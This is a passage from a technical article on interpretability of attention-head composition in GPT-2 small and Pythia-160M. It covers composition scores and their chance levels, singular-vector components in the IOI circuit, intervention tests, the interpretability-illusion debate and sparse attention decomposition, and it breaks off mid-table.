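The squared composition score is a weighted average of such squared cosines, so for randomly oriented heads it also averages 1/768, whatever the singular values. This produces the chance score that Elhage and colleagues had to subtract. The singular values do affect how far individual pairs stray from this average. If each head used a single direction, the score would be the absolute value of one cosine, which could easily be near 0 or twice the typical size. With 64 equally strong directions in each head, the variation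 is about 1%, according to a formula that Yamagiwa and colleagues derive for random subspaces.

The tighter score's chance level varies between pairs of heads. It is still 0.036 when each head uses one direction, but it rises to 0.29 when each uses 64 with equal strength, because the numerator then includes 4,096 squared cosines while the denominator includes only 64 matches. A score of 0.3 could therefore be far above chance for one pair and near chance for another. Comparing pairs would require a separate baseline for each, which makes a scale that ends at 1 somewhat less convenient.

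Searching for the best match also raises the chance level. A random cosine is nearly normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.036. Among 4,096 independent values, the largest absolute value is typically about 0.14, or 3.8 standard deviations from 0. The cosines in one interaction matrix are not quite independent, because the directions within each head are perpendicular. Jiang (2006), in *How many entries of a typical orthogonal matrix can be approximated by independent normals?*, proved that a block of a random orthogonal matrix behaves like a table of independent normal values only if its sides grow more slowly than the square root of the dimension. Here the block has sides of 64, and the square root of the dimension is about 28.

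If the directions are random, the expected number of cosines whose absolute value exceeds a threshold is 4,096 times the probability that a single one does, even if the cosines are not independent. That number is about 0.4 for a threshold of 0.14 and less than 0.04 for a threshold of 0.16. So a largest cosine of 0.14 is unremarkable, but random directions would give one above 0.16 in fewer than 4% of head pairs.

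The same calculation applies to a search through all 28,512 possible links in GPT-2 small, which involves about 117 million cosines:

| Quantity for random directions in 768 dimensions | Typical size |
|---|---|
| One cosine | 0.036 |
| Composition score | 0.036 |
| Largest of 64 × 64 cosines | 0.14 |
| Largest of 117 million cosines | 0.21 |

Because of these levels, single cosines can reveal a link that the whole-matrix score doesn't show. A perfect match between two directions barely changes the score, but it appears as a 1 in a table of cosines where the next largest value is probably near 0.14.

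Random directions are a weak baseline, however, because trained heads share a residual stream whose activations vary mostly along certain directions. Many heads may read and write along these directions without having any particular connection to each other. A cosine of 0.25 in GPT-2 small is very unlikely to come from random orientation, but it could come from a direction that many heads use.

### Reading singular vectors as lists of tokens

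This algebra works whether or not individual singular vectors mean anything. Millidge and Black (2022), one of the precursors that Yamagiwa and colleagues cite, tried to interpret these vectors as lists of tokens. They multiplied the singular vectors on the residual-stream side of a weight matrix by the unembedding matrix, which a model normally uses to turn its final residual vector into a score for every token. They used the highest-scoring tokens to describe each vector's direction.

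Many of the lists had a clear theme. In GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers of 16 heads, the write directions of head 10 in layer 22 gave separate lists about writing, recordings, newspapers and social media. Random matrices gave no such themes. Since the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, Millidge and Black also read the other end of each direction, and sometimes found opposite meanings at the two ends, such as fire and ice.

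To see how common the themes were, Millidge and Black labeled 960 directions by hand, 40 from the input weights of each MLP layer in GPT-2 medium. They accepted a direction if roughly 70 to 80% of its tokens fitted one theme, and the share of accepted directions rose with depth. They then used GPT-3 to label the first 30 directions of the MLP matrices in three sizes of GPT-2, and it labeled about 70 to 80% of them as having a theme. This figure is probably too high, because GPT-3 tended to give themes to unrelated words, and a second prompt that checked its answers only partly corrected this. Themes also became rarer among weaker directions in the hand labels, but not in GPT-3's. For attention heads, Millidge and Black gave examples and impressions but no comparable count.

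Besides reading the token lists, Millidge and Black removed single components from the weights. Removing the component related to fire from head 3 in layer 22 lowered the probability of "fire" after a prompt that called for it, and did so more than removing other components. Removing a component related to ice raised that probability. So at least some of these directions affect the output in the way their tokens suggest. But removing one component rarely changed the model's overall behavior, which they attributed to similar processing elsewhere in the network.

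Later work also treats singular directions as units. *Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) splits heads and MLP layers into these directions and finds separate computations within a single head on tasks including IOI. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (2026) decomposes MLP weights similarly, as an alternative to training a second model to find interpretable directions.

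The token lists are much weaker evidence about composition, because Millidge and Black did not compare the write directions of one head with the read directions of another. A list shows how a direction would affect the output if its signal went straight to the unembedding matrix. A signal that a later head reads need not resemble any set of words. For example, the S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit mostly send the position of a name.

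The method also worked much less well on QK matrices, through which Q- and K-composition act. Millidge and Black suggested that these matrices often match tokens regardless of what the tokens are, as induction heads do, which would make a list of tokens look meaningless. Most directions in the early layers were hard to interpret too. Even a clear list of tokens describes a direction only roughly. When they used a direction's own top tokens to search for it, the resulting vector had a cosine of only about 0.5 with the original.

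They observed that the singular vector with the largest singular value often had no theme, with the most common words at one end and the rarest at the other. This matters for the composition score, which gives this direction more weight than any other. If many heads write and read along it, their scores would rise together without indicating a link between any particular heads.

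## 2024: Comparing one direction at a time in GPT-2

Merullo and colleagues applied the composition score to known links from the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, such as head 3.0 to head 7.9 through values and head 7.9 to head 9.9 through queries. These pairs did not reliably score higher than pairs with a random head, and most of the results looked like noise.

Yamagiwa and colleagues later quantified this by ranking all 9,504 pairs of an earlier and a later head by composition score and checking how early heads from IOI classes appeared. By their labels, 36 of the 144 heads belong to such a class. They summarised each ranking by the area under its precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.25 for a random one. Ranking by composition score gave areas of 0.227 for queries, 0.352 for keys and 0.215 for values, so it beat a random ranking only for keys. This tests whether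 heads belong to the circuit, which is easier than testing whether a particular pair is linked.

Merullo and colleagues suspected that the score fails because every head reads from and writes to many subspaces to some extent, and these overlaps obscure the overlap that matters. They therefore split each head into its 64 components and scored the components separately.

### The score of one component

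Take component k of the writer's OV matrix and leave the reader whole. In the notation used for the interaction matrix, the component is σ_k u_k v_k^T, and M is the reader's matrix. Since v_k has length 1,

```
‖M (σ_k u_k v_k^T)‖ = σ_k ‖M u_k‖
‖σ_k u_k v_k^T‖     = σ_k

score_k = σ_k ‖M u_k‖ / (‖M‖ σ_k) = ‖M u_k‖ / ‖M‖
```

The component's own singular value cancels. Expanding M in its singular vectors, as for the whole-head score, gives

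```
score_k² = sum over i of a_i cos² θ_ik      a_i = τ_i² / (sum of all τ²)
```

This is a weighted average of the squared cosines between one write direction and all the reader's directions. In the toy example, the reader that exactly matched the weaker write direction had a whole-head score of only 0.37. Scoring the writer's two components separately against that reader gives 0 for the stronger component and 1 for the weaker one.

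The cancellation also removes information about signal strength. The score measures only how well a component's direction fits the reading head, so two components that write in the same direction get the same score even if one writes a hundred times more strongly.

The reader's singular values still count. Suppose the reader has singular values 3 and 1. A write direction that matches its strong read direction scores √0.9, or 0.95, while one that matches its weak read direction scores √0.1, or 0.32. The cosine is 1 in both cases. To remove this weighting too, one has to split the reader as well:

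| Writer | Reader | Squared score |
|---|---|---|
| Whole head | Whole head | sum over i and j of a_i b_j cos² θ_ij |
| Component j | Whole head | sum over i of a_i cos² θ_ij |
| Whole head | Component i | sum over j of b_j cos² θ_ij |
| Component j | Component i | cos² θ_ij |

In the last row, the composition score is just the absolute cosine similarity of two singular vectors. Merullo and colleagues used all four versions.

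### How averaging hides one strong link

The first two rows of the table are connected. The squared whole-head score is the average of the squared component scores, weighted by each component's share b_k of the writer's squared singular values:

```
score² = sum over k of b_k score_k²
```

If two heads again have 64 equal singular values each, a component that lies entirely within the reader's subspace scores √(1/64), or 0.125, the highest score possible with such a reader.

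| Link between the heads | Best component | Typical other component | Whole head |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04 | 0.036 | 0.036 |
| Through one direction | 0.125 | 0.036 | 0.039 |
| Through all 64 directions | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

In the second row, the linked component's squared score is 12 times the typical one. Because it is only one of 64 components, the average of the squares rises by just 17% and the whole-head score by 8%. If the heads were otherwise random, an 8% rise would be detectable, because their scores would vary by only about 1%. But trained heads overlap to very different degrees for many reasons, so a rise this small doesn't stand out. The component scores show the link clearly because they compare the linked direction with 63 others from the same head.

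The link in the third row is as strong as it could be, but every component has the same score, so none stands out. Looking for outliers among components therefore finds strong links only when they are concentrated in a few directions.

### Outliers in GPT-2 small

The S-inhibition heads matched the second row. Component 8.6.2 scored 5 standard deviations above the average for head 8.6 against the queries of name mover 9.9, far higher than the head's other 63 components or the head as a whole. Each of the other S-inhibition heads also had one dominant component, such as 7.9.6 in head 7.9 and 8.10.1 in head 8.10. Merullo and colleagues tested only one name mover in detail, but reported that the choice of name mover made little difference.

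None of these three components has the largest singular value in its head, and component 7.9.6 ranks seventh in head 7.9. A method that kept only each head's strongest write direction would have missed all three links.

For V-composition, Merullo and colleagues compared the components of duplicate-token head 3.0 with the direction along which 7.9.6 reads its values. Components 3.0.1 and 3.0.2 were clear outliers. The scores are absolute cosines because each comparison is between single directions. The plotted values reach about 0.25, whereas the largest of 64 cosines between random directions is usually about 0.09.

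A cosine of 0.25 is thus very unlikely to be chance, but it is far from a match. Even if both components had a cosine of 0.25 with the read direction, their plane would contain only an eighth of that direction's squared length. The rest would lie outside the plane, where other heads, MLP layers or the embeddings could write.

Merullo and colleagues examined what these two directions encode by running the model on long sequences of random tokens with some duplicates inserted. The duplicated tokens separated quite well from the rest when projected onto the two directions. The directions therefore seem to mark whether a token has occurred before, which is the information an S-inhibition head needs.

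Merullo and colleagues call such a low-dimensional subspace, which one head writes to and particular later heads read from, a communication channel. In their account, each S-inhibition head writes to a one-dimensional channel and the duplicate-token head to a two-dimensional one. When they edited these components in the running model, the signal to the name mover weakened in most cases. The count of two dimensions is a little uncertain, because if the singular values of 3.0.1 and 3.0.2 are close, the decomposition could have divided one useful direction between two components.

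### Whether 5 standard deviations is enough

The chance of a 5-standard-deviation outlier without a link depends on how the scores are distributed. If the reading head has many equally strong directions, each component score averages many squared cosines and is close to normally distributed. If one read direction dominates, the score is close to the absolute value of a single cosine, which has a much longer upper tail. Real heads lie between these cases.

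| Reader | Chance that some component of one head reaches 5 standard deviations | Expected number of such components in all 28,512 possible links |
|---|---|---|
| Many equal directions | 1 in 55,000 | 0.5 |
| One dominant direction | 1 in 110 | 250 |

Random orientation is therefore a poor explanation for 8.6.2 in either case, because heads 8.6 and 9.9 had already been identified from the circuit. It is even less plausible given the other S-inhibition heads, because each of them would also need to have an outlier by chance. But searching the whole model for outliers of this size, without starting from a circuit, could produce hundreds of false positives if most reading heads were like the one in the second row.

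Trained heads may also share directions without having any particular link, so random orientation is not the only alternative to consider. Merullo and colleagues scored the best component of every head before layer 9 against the queries of head 9.9 and found strong outliers in four heads that earlier circuit analyses had not identified: 6.1, 6.2, 6.7 and 8.3. Head 8.3 scored highest of all, above every S-inhibition head. An outlier of this size is therefore good evidence that two heads are aligned, but much weaker evidence that they work together on indirect objects.

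### A similar component in Pythia-160M

Merullo and colleagues also studied Pythia-160M, a model from a different family that is about the same size as GPT-2 small. They identified head 6.6 as an inhibition head that acts on a mover head, 9.5. Again, one component, 6.6.2, dominated the inhibition signal.

This probably does not replicate the weight-based score, although it looks like a replication. Pythia uses rotary position encoding, so no single QK matrix applies to all pairs of tokens. Merullo and colleagues list this as a reason why their method cannot compute scores for queries and keys in such models. They mention comparing the write directions with the query or key matrix alone as a possible extension, but did not try it. The result for 6.6.2 and 9.5 is better taken as evidence that the inhibition signal uses one direction in Pythia too.

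Rotary encoding does not change the value vectors, so V-composition scores are still valid in Pythia. Induction head 4.11 had a high V-composition score with component 6.6.2. (Pythia's head 4.11 is unrelated to head 4.11 of GPT-2 small, which is a previous-token head.) The two findings suggest a chain from an induction head through an inhibition head to a mover head, as in the IOI circuit. Merullo and colleagues left this chain for later work.

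### No outlier for K-composition

Merullo and colleagues also tested key composition, using two heads from the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. They scored the components of previous-token head 4.11 against the keys of induction head 5.5. No component stood out, so they concentrated on queries and values.

This failure is awkward because K-composition from a previous-token head to an induction head is the best-known link between attention heads and the one for which the composition score first worked. A likely explanation is that this link needs many directions, though Merullo and colleagues did not test this. An S-inhibition head mostly has to convey which of two positions to avoid, and a duplicate-token head can do much of its job by marking a token as repeated. Both signals fit into one or two dimensions. But a previous-token head has to convey which of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens came before.

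A few dimensions are not enough to keep that many tokens distinct. If each token had a random direction in a space of d dimensions, the typical cosine between two different tokens would be 1/√d. In two dimensions this is 0.71, so an induction head would match many wrong tokens. In 64 dimensions it is 0.125, and a true match stands out. Heads that match tokens using many dimensions would show the pattern in the third row of the earlier table, with raised scores for many components and no outlier.

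The plotted scores are consistent with this. The components of 4.11 reach about 0.14 against the keys of 5.5, with no outlier. That is higher than the roughly 0.10 reached by the components of S-inhibition head 8.10 against the queries of 9.9, where there is an outlier. The comparison is rough, because a reading head with a few dominant directions allows higher scores than one with many equal directions.

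Measures that compare whole heads give a similar result. When Yamagiwa and colleagues tested the composition score, it did better than a random ranking only for keys. Its 20 highest K-composition scores include some links from previous-token heads to induction heads, and their own measure of subspace overlap finds more of these links, including some from head 4.11.

*Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) also recovers this link in GPT-2 small, by ranking earlier heads by how strongly they compose with a chosen head. When the chosen head was an induction head and the ranking covered only its keys, a previous-token head appeared in 98% of 100 cases, with a median rank of 3, while duplicate-token heads appeared in only 10%. The rankings seem to depend on the prompt as well as the weights, since the paper compares them with rankings on altered prompts, so they do not show that the link can be found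 from the weights alone.

Merullo and colleagues tested K-composition in detail on only one pair of heads, and other explanations remain possible. Head 5.5 may also get information about previous tokens from head 2.2, or through an MLP layer that the score leaves out. The lack of an outlier is not evidence that two heads have no link.

### Recovering the circuit from the weights

Merullo and colleagues used the component scores to try to find the IOI circuit without running the model. They started from component 7.9.6 and scored every earlier head against the direction along which this component reads its values, which should pick out the duplicate-token and induction heads. They then scored the direction along which it writes against the queries of every later head, which should pick out the name movers.

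Merullo and colleagues plotted these scores beside the scores for head 7.9 as a whole and circled the heads that belong to the circuit. The circled heads were indistinguishable from the noise in the whole-head plots, but more of them stood out in the component plots. They describe the result as almost the full circuit in the main text and, more cautiously, as a large part of it in the appendix.

The search relied heavily on earlier work. Wang and colleagues had used path patching to find that 7.9 is an S-inhibition head, and component 6 was chosen by comparing that head's components with a known name mover. Without this knowledge, a search would have 9,216 possible starting components and could not tell which of the resulting groups of heads perform a task together.

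The search also cannot reach the whole circuit by following its known links. The previous-token heads act on the keys of the induction heads, one step further back than 7.9.6. Finding them would require continuing the search from an induction head through K-composition, but the only K-composition pair that Merullo and colleagues tested showed no outlier. The claim that the search found a large part of the circuit is therefore easier to defend than the claim that it found nearly all of it.

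Merullo and colleagues say the circled heads stand out "qualitatively", but they set no cutoff score for counting a head as found, so how well the heads stand out is a matter of judgment. Circling the correct heads in advance also makes it easy to overlook high scores elsewhere in the plot.

Chance alone would put some circuit heads near the top of the ranking, especially among the later layers. Of the 48 heads after layer 7, 15 belong to the IOI circuit, counting the backup and negative name movers, so six heads picked at random from these layers would include about two from the circuit. Only 9 of the 84 heads before layer 7 belong to it, so six random heads would usually include one or none. A few circled heads at the top are therefore stronger evidence when the search is for heads that write to 7.9.6 than when it is for heads that read from it.

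A stricter test would fix a cutoff in advance, start from each component in turn, and count how many heads above it have a link that path patching confirms. Merullo and colleagues present their version as a starting point for such work.

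## Interventions on the aligned directions

A high alignment score shows that a later head can read what an earlier head writes along some direction. The model may still make little use of this, because the earlier head may rarely write along that direction or other signals may outweigh it. Testing this requires changing the signal in a running model and measuring how the later head responds. Merullo and colleagues did this for the components that stood out in their scores for GPT-2 small, such as 7.9.6, 8.6.2 and 8.10.1.

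Most of the tests measure the attention of name mover 9.9 on IOI prompts. The inhibition score is 9.9's attention to the name that occurs once (Mary) minus its attention to the first occurrence of the repeated name (John). A score of 1 means all the attention goes to Mary, −1 means it all goes to John, and 0 means the two names get equal attention. The average score in the unmodified model is about 0.7.

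### Deleting and isolating components

To delete a component, Merullo and colleagues set its singular value in the OV matrix to zero and split the result back into the two matrices that the model runs with:

```
W_OV = U S V^T      S' = S with one singular value set to 0

new W_O = U √S'     new W_V = √S' V^T
```

Deleting one component leaves the head's other 63 components and the weights that determine its attention unchanged. Deleting the components one at a time shows whether the aligned component matters more than the others in the same head. It usually did, and deleting the component with the highest alignment score generally reduced the inhibition score by 7 to 14%, except in head 7.3, where the deletion had little effect by itself.

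A loss of 7 to 14% is larger than it looks, because each deletion leaves the other three S-inhibition heads intact. But deletion removes the component's output at every token and for every later head, so it doesn't isolate the direct link to head 9.9. Some of the effect of a component in layer 7 could come through heads in layer 8 that pass its signal on.

The reverse test keeps one component in each of the four S-inhibition heads and deletes all the others. The inhibition score fell from 0.7 to 0.3 when the aligned components were kept, and to 0.04 when the components with the largest singular values were kept instead. Four of the 256 components can therefore produce a little under half of the inhibition, and the size of their singular values doesn't explain this. The rest depends on other components, so a single direction per head doesn't fully describe the link. The test is also not fully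 independent of the earlier deletions, because Merullo and colleagues seem to have chosen which components to keep partly by their effect on the inhibition score.

### Choosing which name to avoid

Deleting a component can show that it matters, but not what its signal means. On IOI prompts, the output of an S-inhibition component has one sign when the name to avoid comes first and the opposite sign when it comes second. To test whether this sign controls head 9.9, Merullo and colleagues replaced the whole output of head 8.10 with a multiple of the direction that component 8.10.1 writes along. They used 100 prompts where Mary comes first and 100 where John does.

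Large negative multiples made head 9.9 avoid the first name, and large positive ones made it avoid the second, whichever name was correct. Which sign goes with which name is arbitrary. The inserted vector contains no information from the prompt, because it replaces everything the head would have copied from the other tokens. The direction must therefore represent a position in the text, not a particular name, which agrees with what Wang and colleagues found by altering prompts.

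This test needs controls because any sufficiently long vector in the residual stream will change later attention. Merullo and colleagues repeated the test with random heads and with components that have other roles. These controls sometimes changed the inhibition score but did not select a name by position.

Another experiment tested the link from duplicate-token head 3.0 to the S-inhibition heads by adding vectors from the plane spanned by 3.0.1 and 3.0.2 to the residual stream at one of the names, just before the S-inhibition heads. Moving along the diagonal of this plane marked the name as a duplicate or removed the mark, and this changed which name head 9.9 avoided. The edit and the measurement are two links apart, so the result supports the chain from duplicate-token heads through S-inhibition heads to the name mover.

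Merullo and colleagues made a different kind of edit to Pythia-160M, which has 144 saved versions from training. They took component 6.6.2 from the fully trained model and added it to the same head in earlier versions. This strengthened inhibition, while subtracting the component weakened inhibition.

### Recalling an item from a list

The S-inhibition heads are also active on ordinary web text, mainly in lists and other places where the model should avoid repetition. Merullo and colleagues therefore designed a task with more than two candidates. Each prompt lists some objects to buy, then repeats all but one of them in a different order, and the model has to name the missing object. They used 250 prompts for each list length from 3 to 20. GPT-2 small became less accurate as the lists grew and tended to choose the last object.

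Scaling a single component could only shift head 9.9's attention between the first and last objects. A further experiment scaled three components together, one each from heads 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. It covered all 9,261 combinations of multiples from −100 to 100 in steps of 10, and recorded which object head 9.9 attended to most in each. The settings formed orderly regions, one for each position in the list. As the lists grew, the regions for the middle objects narrowed to wedges, and at around 9 or 10 objects they began to break up.

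Setting the three components to a suitable region raised accuracy from 64% to 86% with three objects. With eight objects, accuracy reached about 51%, roughly what the unmodified model achieves with four. However, the researchers chose the region using the position of the correct answer, which the model was supposed to work out, so the gain doesn't mean that the model became better at finding the missing object. It does show that head 9.9 can follow a pointer sent through these three directions, although the pointer works less well in longer lists.

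Merullo and colleagues propose that the crowded regions might explain why GPT-2 small fails on long lists. This is harder to establish, because the model could also fail if the S-inhibition heads receive the wrong information about which objects are repeated. Models with up to 6.9 billion parameters also get worse with longer lists, though more slowly, and Merullo and colleagues leave open whether those models use the same mechanism.

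### When an edit works through an unused direction

An edit along a direction can have the expected effect even if the model doesn't normally use that direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion. It arises with subspace patching, which takes a model's activations on two prompts, A and B, and replaces the part of B's activation along a unit vector v with the same part of A's:

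```
patched = act_B + (v · act_A − v · act_B) v
```

Their toy network takes a number x, computes three hidden values (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second value plus the third. The output is therefore x, and the signal travels through the third value. The first value also equals x, but the output ignores it. The second value could change the output, but it is always 0. Now patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2:

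```
act_A = (5, 0, 5)      act_B = (1, 0, 1)

patched = (1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1)
output  = 2 × 2 + 1 = 5
```

The patch changes the output from 1 to 5 by turning a difference in the first value, which has no effect on the output, into a change in the second value, which is normally inactive. This result can be mistaken for evidence that v carries the input.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. They studied the MLP in layer 8, which lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers and contributes little to the task. Its hidden layer has 3,072 dimensions, of which at least 2,304 have no effect on its output. They used gradient descent to find a direction in the hidden layer along which patching would make the model choose the wrong name, and another such direction in the residual stream after layer 8.

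The interventions have two measures of success. The fractional logit difference decrease is 1 minus the ratio of the patched logit difference to the original one. It is 0% if patching leaves the logit difference unchanged, and above 100% if the patched model prefers the wrong name on average. Interchange accuracy is the share of patches after which the model predicts the wrong name.

| What the patch replaces | Logit difference decrease | Interchange accuracy |
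|---|---|---|
| Whole hidden layer of the MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part that has no effect on the MLP's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that the name movers' queries ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Gradient of the name movers' attention | 111.5% | 45.1% |

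The direction in the residual stream passes two checks that the MLP direction fails. Patching the whole hidden layer, which includes the MLP direction, doesn't reproduce that direction's effect, and removing the part of the direction that cannot influence the output eliminates most of the effect.

Merullo and colleagues responded to this concern by patching the S-inhibition components between minimally different IOI prompts, which gave a logit difference decrease of 97.5% and an interchange accuracy of 35%. They compare this with a baseline of −8% and 0%, and with 111.5% and 45.1% for a vector optimised for the task. Neither comparison is quite right, because the table shows that the baseline comes from patching the whole MLP, which is a different location, and that the second pair of figures is for the gradient direction. The direction that Makelov and colleagues optimised did considerably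 better. A fairer reference is patching the whole residual stream, which gives 123.6% and 54.8%, and the S-inhibition components achieve a large part of that.

In the illusion, patching a direction has an effect even though the model doesn't normally use that direction, so a large effect can't rule the illusion out. There are better reasons to trust the S-inhibition components. A head's write directions are perpendicular, so patching its output along one of them replaces what that component wrote with exactly what it writes on the other prompt, and can't send a signal the component never produces. Another component could normally cancel the signal, but then the head as a whole would have little effect, and Wang and colleagues had shown by path patching that the S-inhibition heads have a large effect.

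The results of Makelov and colleagues also support a low-dimensional link here. They used the model's predictions to learn a direction in the residual stream, and the S-inhibition heads write along it. This direction had a cosine similarity of about 0.78 with the gradient of the name movers' attention, which reflects what those heads respond to, compared with about 0.04 for random directions.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the term "illusion". They argue that activations usually vary along some directions that later layers ignore, so a faithful direction will often have an ignored part too. Their example is the faithful direction in the toy network, (0, 0, 1), which is the third hidden value. The part of it that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that patching with this vector moves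 the output only from 1 to 1.8, so by that standard even the faithful direction would count as an illusion.

The example is weaker than it looks, because subspace patching uses unit vectors and (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of only 0.45. Rescaling it to length 1 gives a patched output of 5, the correct value. The toy network can't really test this check. It has a single output, so the effective part of every direction that influences the output lies along the same line, and the faithful and illusory directions both pass.

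The more general objection still stands, and Makelov and colleagues accept part of it. They note that rotating the toy network's hidden layer can turn the illusory direction into the faithful one. In a real model, they use the boundaries between heads and MLP layers to decide which description is natural. They also found illusory directions after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices, which is hard to explain if these directions reflect something the MLP has learned.

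Wu and colleagues also regard an interchange accuracy of 4.2% as a failure to find any structure, and cite values around 85% from their own work on another model. Makelov and colleagues had argued in their original paper that several parts of a circuit often contribute to the same signal, so one part can matter even if it doesn't change the prediction on its own. This disagreement matters less for the S-inhibition components, whose interchange accuracy of 35% is well above the disputed range.

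### A strong alignment with little effect

Component 8.3.0 is the clearest case where a high alignment score did not correspond to a large effect under intervention. It had the highest alignment score with the queries of head 9.9, but when Merullo and colleagues deleted it, the inhibition score on IOI prompts fell by less than 0.01. Deletions of the S-inhibition components lowered the score by about 0.05 to 0.1, if the 7 to 14% drop is relative to the average of 0.7.

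Head 8.3 may serve a different purpose. On web text, it often attends to a word that could plausibly come next. Merullo and colleagues tested this with 84 pairs of sentences in which an earlier noun either suits a later verb or does not, such as "book" followed by "reading" or by "eating". Head 8.3 gave about 35% of its attention to suitable nouns and about 5% to unsuitable ones. If it passes information about which words are relevant to head 9.9, its effect would be hard to detect on IOI prompts, since both names are plausible continuations.

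To test this, the researchers chose web text where head 8.3 attends strongly to a word and added −1000 times the write direction of 8.3.0 to the residual stream. On average, head 9.9's attention to that word rose from 9% to 12%, but the result varied between examples. One complication is that head 8.3 attends to the last token of a phrase such as "the corridor", while a head that copies the phrase should start with the first token.

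This is weak evidence for the proposed role. The multiplier is ten times the largest used in the list task, and a vector that long can dominate the residual stream after layer normalisation. A better test would run the model on the same web text with 8.3.0 deleted and measure whether head 9.9 attends less to the relevant words. Merullo and colleagues report the deletion only for IOI prompts.

Whether 8.3.0 is a false positive depends on what the composition score should predict. Scaling 8.3.0 changed the inhibition score, so head 9.9 can read the direction, but the scaling did not select a name by position. The composition score was wrong if it should predict that the component helps with IOI. The model could plausibly use the link between 8.3.0 and head 9.9 on other text, but this is unconfirmed.

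Alternatively, 8.3.0 may just write along one of the directions for common and rare words that many heads could share, since it has the largest singular value in its head. Scoring 8.3.0 against the queries of other heads in the same layer would help check this.

### Learning which directions a task needs

One can also reverse the procedure and let a task determine which directions matter, without using alignment at all. *Beyond Components* does this in GPT-2 small for the heads and MLP layers together. It decomposes each matrix, including its bias terms, and gives every component a mask value m between 0 and 1. The model's weights stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts the masks to minimise

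```
KL(original predictions ‖ masked predictions) + λ × (sum of all m)
```

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the masked model's predictions depart from the original ones. The second pushes masks towards zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. In the OV and MLP matrices, a masked component still receives input from a slightly altered prompt with a different answer. Later layers therefore receive the kind of activations they normally do, which setting the component to zero does not guarantee. In the QK matrices, the masked part is removed because a second set of attention logits would interfere with the first.

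The method was applied to IOI and two other tasks. In the greater-than task, the model completes "The treaty lasted from the year 1314 to the year 13" with a later year. In the pronoun task, it completes "So David is a really great friend, isn't" with "he".

| Task | Components kept | KL divergence | Accuracy, masked / full | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 8.7% | 0.21 | 0.70 / 0.79 | 0.77 |
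| Greater-than | 4.8% | 0.23 | not given | 0.33 |
| Gender pronoun | 3.2% | 0.13 | 0.75 / 0.77 | 0.86 |

Exact match is presumably the share of prompts on which the masked and full models make the same prediction. The pronoun result is good, and the IOI result is reasonable given how much was removed. For the greater-than task, an exact match of 0.33 doesn't fit well with the paper's claim of minimal impact on performance. Many years are correct answers, so the masked model may still be correct when it predicts a different year from the full model, but the table has no accuracy figures to confirm this.

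The IOI masks were highest in heads that Wang and colleagues had identified, especially the name movers. This supports the idea that a head performs a given task through a small share of its components. The masks also show again that a component's size is a poor guide to its importance. In the pronoun task, the strongest write direction of head 11.7 favours words such as "herself" and "her", but its mask is almost zero. The direction's average activation is 0.755 on prompts about men and 0.774 on prompts about women, so it can't help the model tell the two apart.

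*Beyond Components* tests the pronoun directions causally by replacing their activations with the averages from prompts of the opposite gender. This changed 83.5% of "he" predictions to "she", but only 4.7% of "she" predictions to "he". The near-complete reversals that the paper emphasises also required multiplying the singular values. A factor of 2 raised the figures to 100% and 67%, and a factor of 5 gave 100% for both. The unamplified result is the better guide to what the model normally does, and it shows a strong effect only from "he" to "she".

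These interventions change the final residual stream, after all the heads have run. They show that the directions can influence the output directly, but they don't test whether a later head reads them. The masks don't test this either, because the analysis treats each matrix separately. A study of composition would still have to compare the write directions the masks keep in one head with the read directions they keep in another.

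## 2024 to 2025: Finding which directions carry a signal on a given input

As component 8.3.0 showed, two heads can be closely aligned without the link mattering much on a particular kind of text. Which links matter also depends on what is in the residual stream. For example, if every token carries the same signal, that signal doesn't affect where the later head attends.

In "Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing", Franco and Crovella combined the weights with the activations from a single run of the model. Their method starts from a head that attends strongly to some token and finds which of the head's read directions account for that attention. It then looks for the earlier heads that wrote along those directions. The method doesn't require altered prompts or patching.

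### Splitting one attention logit

In GPT-2 small, the singular value decomposition of a QK matrix splits the logit between an attending token i and an attended token j into up to 64 terms:

```
s_ij = sum over k of t_k      t_k = σ_k (u_k · x_i)(v_k · x_j)
```

A few of the terms are usually large and positive, while the rest are positive and negative values that roughly cancel. This pattern is the sparse attention decomposition of the paper's title. Terms with fairly small singular values can be among the largest, so the pattern doesn't come from a few singular values dominating the matrix. One explanation, which *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) examines, is that training aligns the singular vectors with the features a head responds to.

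To separate signal from noise, Franco and Crovella discard the largest set of terms that sums to zero or less. The remaining terms, whose indices form a set S, are the largest positive ones. Usually 20 or fewer terms remain, and often only two or three.

The next step is to find out which earlier heads supplied the signal. Let o_h be the vector that head h added to the residual stream at the attending token. Its contribution is

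```
c_h = sum over k in S of √σ_k (u_k · o_h)
```

Franco and Crovella choose the sign of each u_k so that u_k · x_i is positive. The same formula with v_k gives the contributions at the attended token, and the square root divides each singular value equally between the two tokens. They also fold the learned parts of layer normalisation into the weights and rescale each o_h by the factor the normalisation applies to the whole vector.

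The method draws edges from the smallest set of earlier heads that supplies at least 70% of the total contribution. If one of those heads puts more than half of its attention on a single token, the method repeats the procedure from that head.

Take a later head with three pairs of singular vectors:

| k | σ_k | u_k · x_i | v_k · x_j | Term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 | −0.5 | −2 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 12 |
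| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The logit is 11.5. The terms −2 and 1.5 sum to −0.5, so the rule discards them and keeps only the term with index 1. Now suppose that two earlier heads, A and B, wrote to the attending token, and that the embedding supplied the rest:

| Earlier head | Along u_0 | Along u_1 | Along u_2 | Contribution, all directions | Contribution, kept direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
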